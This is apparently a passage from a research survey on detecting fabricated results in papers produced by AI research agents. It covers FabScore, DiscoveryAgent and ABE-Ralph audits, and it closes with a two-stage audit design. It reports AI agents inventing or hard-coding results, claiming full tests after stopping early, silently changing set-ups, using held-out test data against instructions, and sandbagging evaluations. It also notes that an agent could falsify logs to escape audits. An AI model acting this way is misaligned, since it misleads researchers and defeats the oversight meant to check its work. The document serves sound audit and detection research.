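Six AI researchers checked the fabrications that FabScore reported in 30 randomly chosen papers. Two researchers examined each claim separately and then agreed on a verdict. The researchers confirmed 142 of 144 reported fabrications (98.6%) when Claude Code carried out the audit and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when Codex did. Most of Codex's false alarms were claims the researchers thought the evidence could not settle either way.

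The 98.6% is a positive predictive value. Chen and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, because finding every fabrication in a paper by hand takes too long. But Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same 30 papers, so Claude Code must have missed at least 128, and its sensitivity was at most 53%. This assumes that both agents divided the papers into claims in much the same way. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full study because it made fewer false accusations, so the rates below are probably too low.

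### Fabrication rates by system

The 144 papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as main author. The newest system is FARS (Tang, Sun and colleagues, *FARS*, 2026).

| Source | Papers | Fabricated claims | Unverifiable claims | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43% |
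| MLR-Agent | 30 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81% |
| FARS | 30 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10% |
| All | 144 | 21.2% | 28.8% | 48% |

Accepted conference papers seem to have a much lower share of fabricated claims than rejected ones, but FabScore could not check two-thirds of their claims. Among the claims it could check, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones.

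About 40% of these fabrications, or roughly 8% of all claims, involved hard-coded, simulated or mock values. Most of the others were wrong formulas, steps that differed from the description, or numbers that conflicted with the logs, rather than invented results in the narrower sense.

Tang and colleagues gave human volunteers the code, logs and raw outputs from FARS, and the volunteers reported integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (28%), compared with FabScore's 10%. The volunteers' checklist was longer than FabScore's and included nonexistent references and unfair comparisons. Only 16 of the 282 reviews both described fabricated results and recorded a formal violation, so this wider definition of a problem may explain much of the gap.

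The conference's AI reviewers missed most of the fabrications FabScore found. They raised concerns about 142 (14%) of the 1,027 fabricated claims, which were spread across 38 papers. They noticed about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications, mainly because they looked for contradictions within the paper and rarely compared it with the code. AI reviewers that see only the paper do little better than guessing. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), three models told fabricated papers from real ones with 45% to 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

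### How much of the record the auditor sees

Luo and colleagues had already found that logs and code help an AI auditor spot faulty methods. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether logs and code also help an auditor spot false claims. Their research system records every request to its helper agents and keeps a version history of the code. They took 50 claims from its final report on classifying variable stars and altered 25, for example by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered claims.

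The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.667, so the low score means the auditor flagged very few. It probably caught about a sixth of the altered claims.

The same auditor did worse on records from two other research systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one case, the correct figure was in a second file that the summary only pointed to, and three of six audits missed the change. In another, the altered report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose and to judge the model. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Records therefore need to link each result to the run that produced it.

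Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to review a paper with 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the full record and an AI auditor to question, and found an average of 3.5 each, about a tenth of the total. The difference is large for such a small study, but it doesn't isolate the value of the record, because the first group was not allowed to use AI tools.

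In both experiments, the researchers altered the report but not the record, so the results do not show how well an auditor would do against an agent that had also falsified its logs.

### Code that runs but tests the wrong thing

An agent's code can run without errors and still fail to test the claim. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, a system for guiding and auditing agents that reproduce published machine-learning experiments. It first turns the original paper into a list of requirements, such as the data, the baselines and the parts the model must contain. It then checks whether the new numbers agree with the published ones, whether the procedure fits the paper's reasoning, and whether the code contains the required parts.

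The code ran successfully in 28 of 30 attempts (93%), but only 13 attempts had none of the faults in this table. Some attempts had more than one fault.

| Fault | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early but claiming a full test | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Changing the set-up without saying so | 6 | A pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch |
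| Replacing the method | 5 | The agent looked up matching text instead of generating answers |
| Testing at too small a scale | 4 | Simple models beat the published method, which reversed the original conclusion |
| Saving correct numbers under the wrong names | 2 | A program could not find the scores |

Comparing numbers did little to prevent these faults. When Yu and colleagues removed that check, the average quality score fell by 0.7 points, from 44.2 to 43.5. Removing the check on the procedure lowered it by 5.5 points. The scores measure the quality of the reproduction rather than the share of faults detected, and the paper gives no false positive rate for the audit. ABE-Ralph's reproduction audit also needs a published experiment to compare against, and new research doesn't have one.

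DiscoveryAgent made similar mistakes. In one project it downloaded the held-out test data, against its instructions. An auditor traced the download to a particular round, and the researchers restarted from an earlier checkpoint. In a genetics project it grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it put all genes beginning with "CD" in the same family. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the results in both projects.

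A correct table can also appear beside false statements about how the study worked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 gave accurate numbers from the result files but made three unsupported claims about the study's design. FabScore would not detect those claims, because it checks only numbers and figures.

### Cost, randomness and missing records

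Repeating a whole project can be expensive. The first public run of FARS cost about $186,000 for 166 papers, or $1,120 each. That includes generating ideas and writing the papers, so rerunning only the experiments should cost less. Chen and colleagues used a single graphics processor and had to leave some long experiments unverified.

Rerunning an honest experiment may give a different number. ABE-Ralph accepts a number if it is within a fixed percentage of the original and the method still beats or trails its baseline as before. A fixed percentage can be too strict or too loose. Suppose an agent reports 72% on 200 questions and the evaluator allows a difference of 5% of that score, or 3.6 points. If the rerun uses 200 new questions, the two scores will differ by more than this about 42% of the time by chance alone. If it uses the same questions and only ten of the answers vary between runs,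 honest scores will seldom differ by more than 2.2 points, so the limit could accept an invented score three points too high. The evaluator should set the limit from the spread of several reruns.

A dishonest agent benefits from missing records, because FabScore classifies a claim as unverifiable when there is no code. An evaluator can remove this advantage by requiring code and logs and auditing any run that lacks them. Altered records are harder to handle, because an agent that can edit its log could remove the evidence. The program that runs the agent should therefore save each output where the agent cannot change it. FARS puts each task's outputs under version control as soon as the task ends, which makes later changes easier to trace.

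An evaluator can't rerun a physical experiment from its files, but may be able to compare the report with data saved by the instrument, as ORI investigators did with printed tapes from a radioactivity counter. Without such data, the evaluator can only repeat the experiment or rely on statistical tests.

### Why a rerun does not expose sandbagging

A sandbagged score agrees with the execution log, so checking the records won't reveal the sandbagging. If the evaluator repeats the test while the model still has the same reason to hold back, the model will probably get about the same score, which makes the false impression of its ability more convincing.

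Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes performs at full strength. If it holds back in 90% of runs, independently each time, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one at full strength. If it holds back every time, the evaluator has to change the conditions, for instance by training the model on correct solutions or removing signs that it is being tested.

### Comparison with the statistical tests

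The methods differ in the access they need and in the faults they detect.

| Check | Access needed | Cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Reported numbers, preferably with raw data | Very low per run, but may need many runs | Invented numbers with odd digits, spread or correlations | Good simulations and most misattributed numbers |
| Reading code and logs | Code, logs and saved outputs | An auditor's time for each run | Hard-coded results, substituted data and misattributed numbers | Falsified logs |
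| Rerunning the code | Code, data and suitable hardware | Up to the cost of the original computation | Numbers that the code does not produce | Hard-coded results and unsuitable methods |
| Running the agent again | The agent and the task | The full cost of another run | Results that the agent cannot repeat | Faults that every run shares, including sandbagging |

An evaluator who has the code and logs should give them more weight than a digit test. Statistical tests are most useful when there are too many runs to audit or the records are missing. Huang and colleagues' table detector, for example, needs only the finished paper.

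### A two-stage audit

Trial sponsors can use central monitoring to decide which hospitals to visit. An organisation could use the same approach with AI agents, applying quick statistical tests to every run and then auditing the code and logs of the runs they flag. It would also audit a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many fabrications the tests had missed. Cragg and colleagues found that many studies of trial monitoring lacked such a check. No published study appears to have tried the full design on AI agents.

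Let N be the number of runs and F the number that the tests flag. The audit finds a fabricated runs among the flagged ones and r in a random sample of m unflagged ones. The estimated sensitivity of the tests is

a / [a + (N − F) × r / m]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain fabricated results, and the tests have a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 5%. The tests flag 85 runs, 40 of them fabricated. The evaluator audits all 85 and a random sample of 100 from the other 915. If seven runs in the sample are fabricated, the tests missed an estimated 915 × 7/100 ≈ 64 fabricated runs. Their estimated sensitivity is then 40/(40 + 64), or 38%, which is close to the true 40%. The evaluator has audited 185 runs instead of 1,000.

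A random audit of 100 runs still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If it finds seven fabrications, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 24% to 60%. If an audit of 300 finds 20, the range narrows to roughly 30–50%. Even if an audit of 100 found no fabrications, up to 3% of the unflagged runs, or 27 of them, could still be fabricated.

These figures assume a perfect audit. If the audit misses half of all fabrications, which is about the best that Claude Code could have done in the FabScore comparison, the estimated number of fabrications will be half the true number. The estimated sensitivity of the tests will stay about the same if the audit misses the same share in both groups, but it will be wrong if the audit catches a larger share in one group than in the other. Hiding from the auditor which runs were flagged reduces this risk, as does having people recheck some of the audits.

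To save money, the auditor can follow FabScore's order, reading the logs first and rerunning code only for claims the logs don't settle. The evaluator should choose the random sample after the runs have finished, so that no agent can predict whether it will be audited.

The audits can also improve the tests. Runs that pass a thorough audit can join the trusted reference group, and confirmed fabrications show which digits, spreads and correlations to look for. Cases from the random sample are especially useful because flagged cases overrepresent the fabrication methods the tests already detect.
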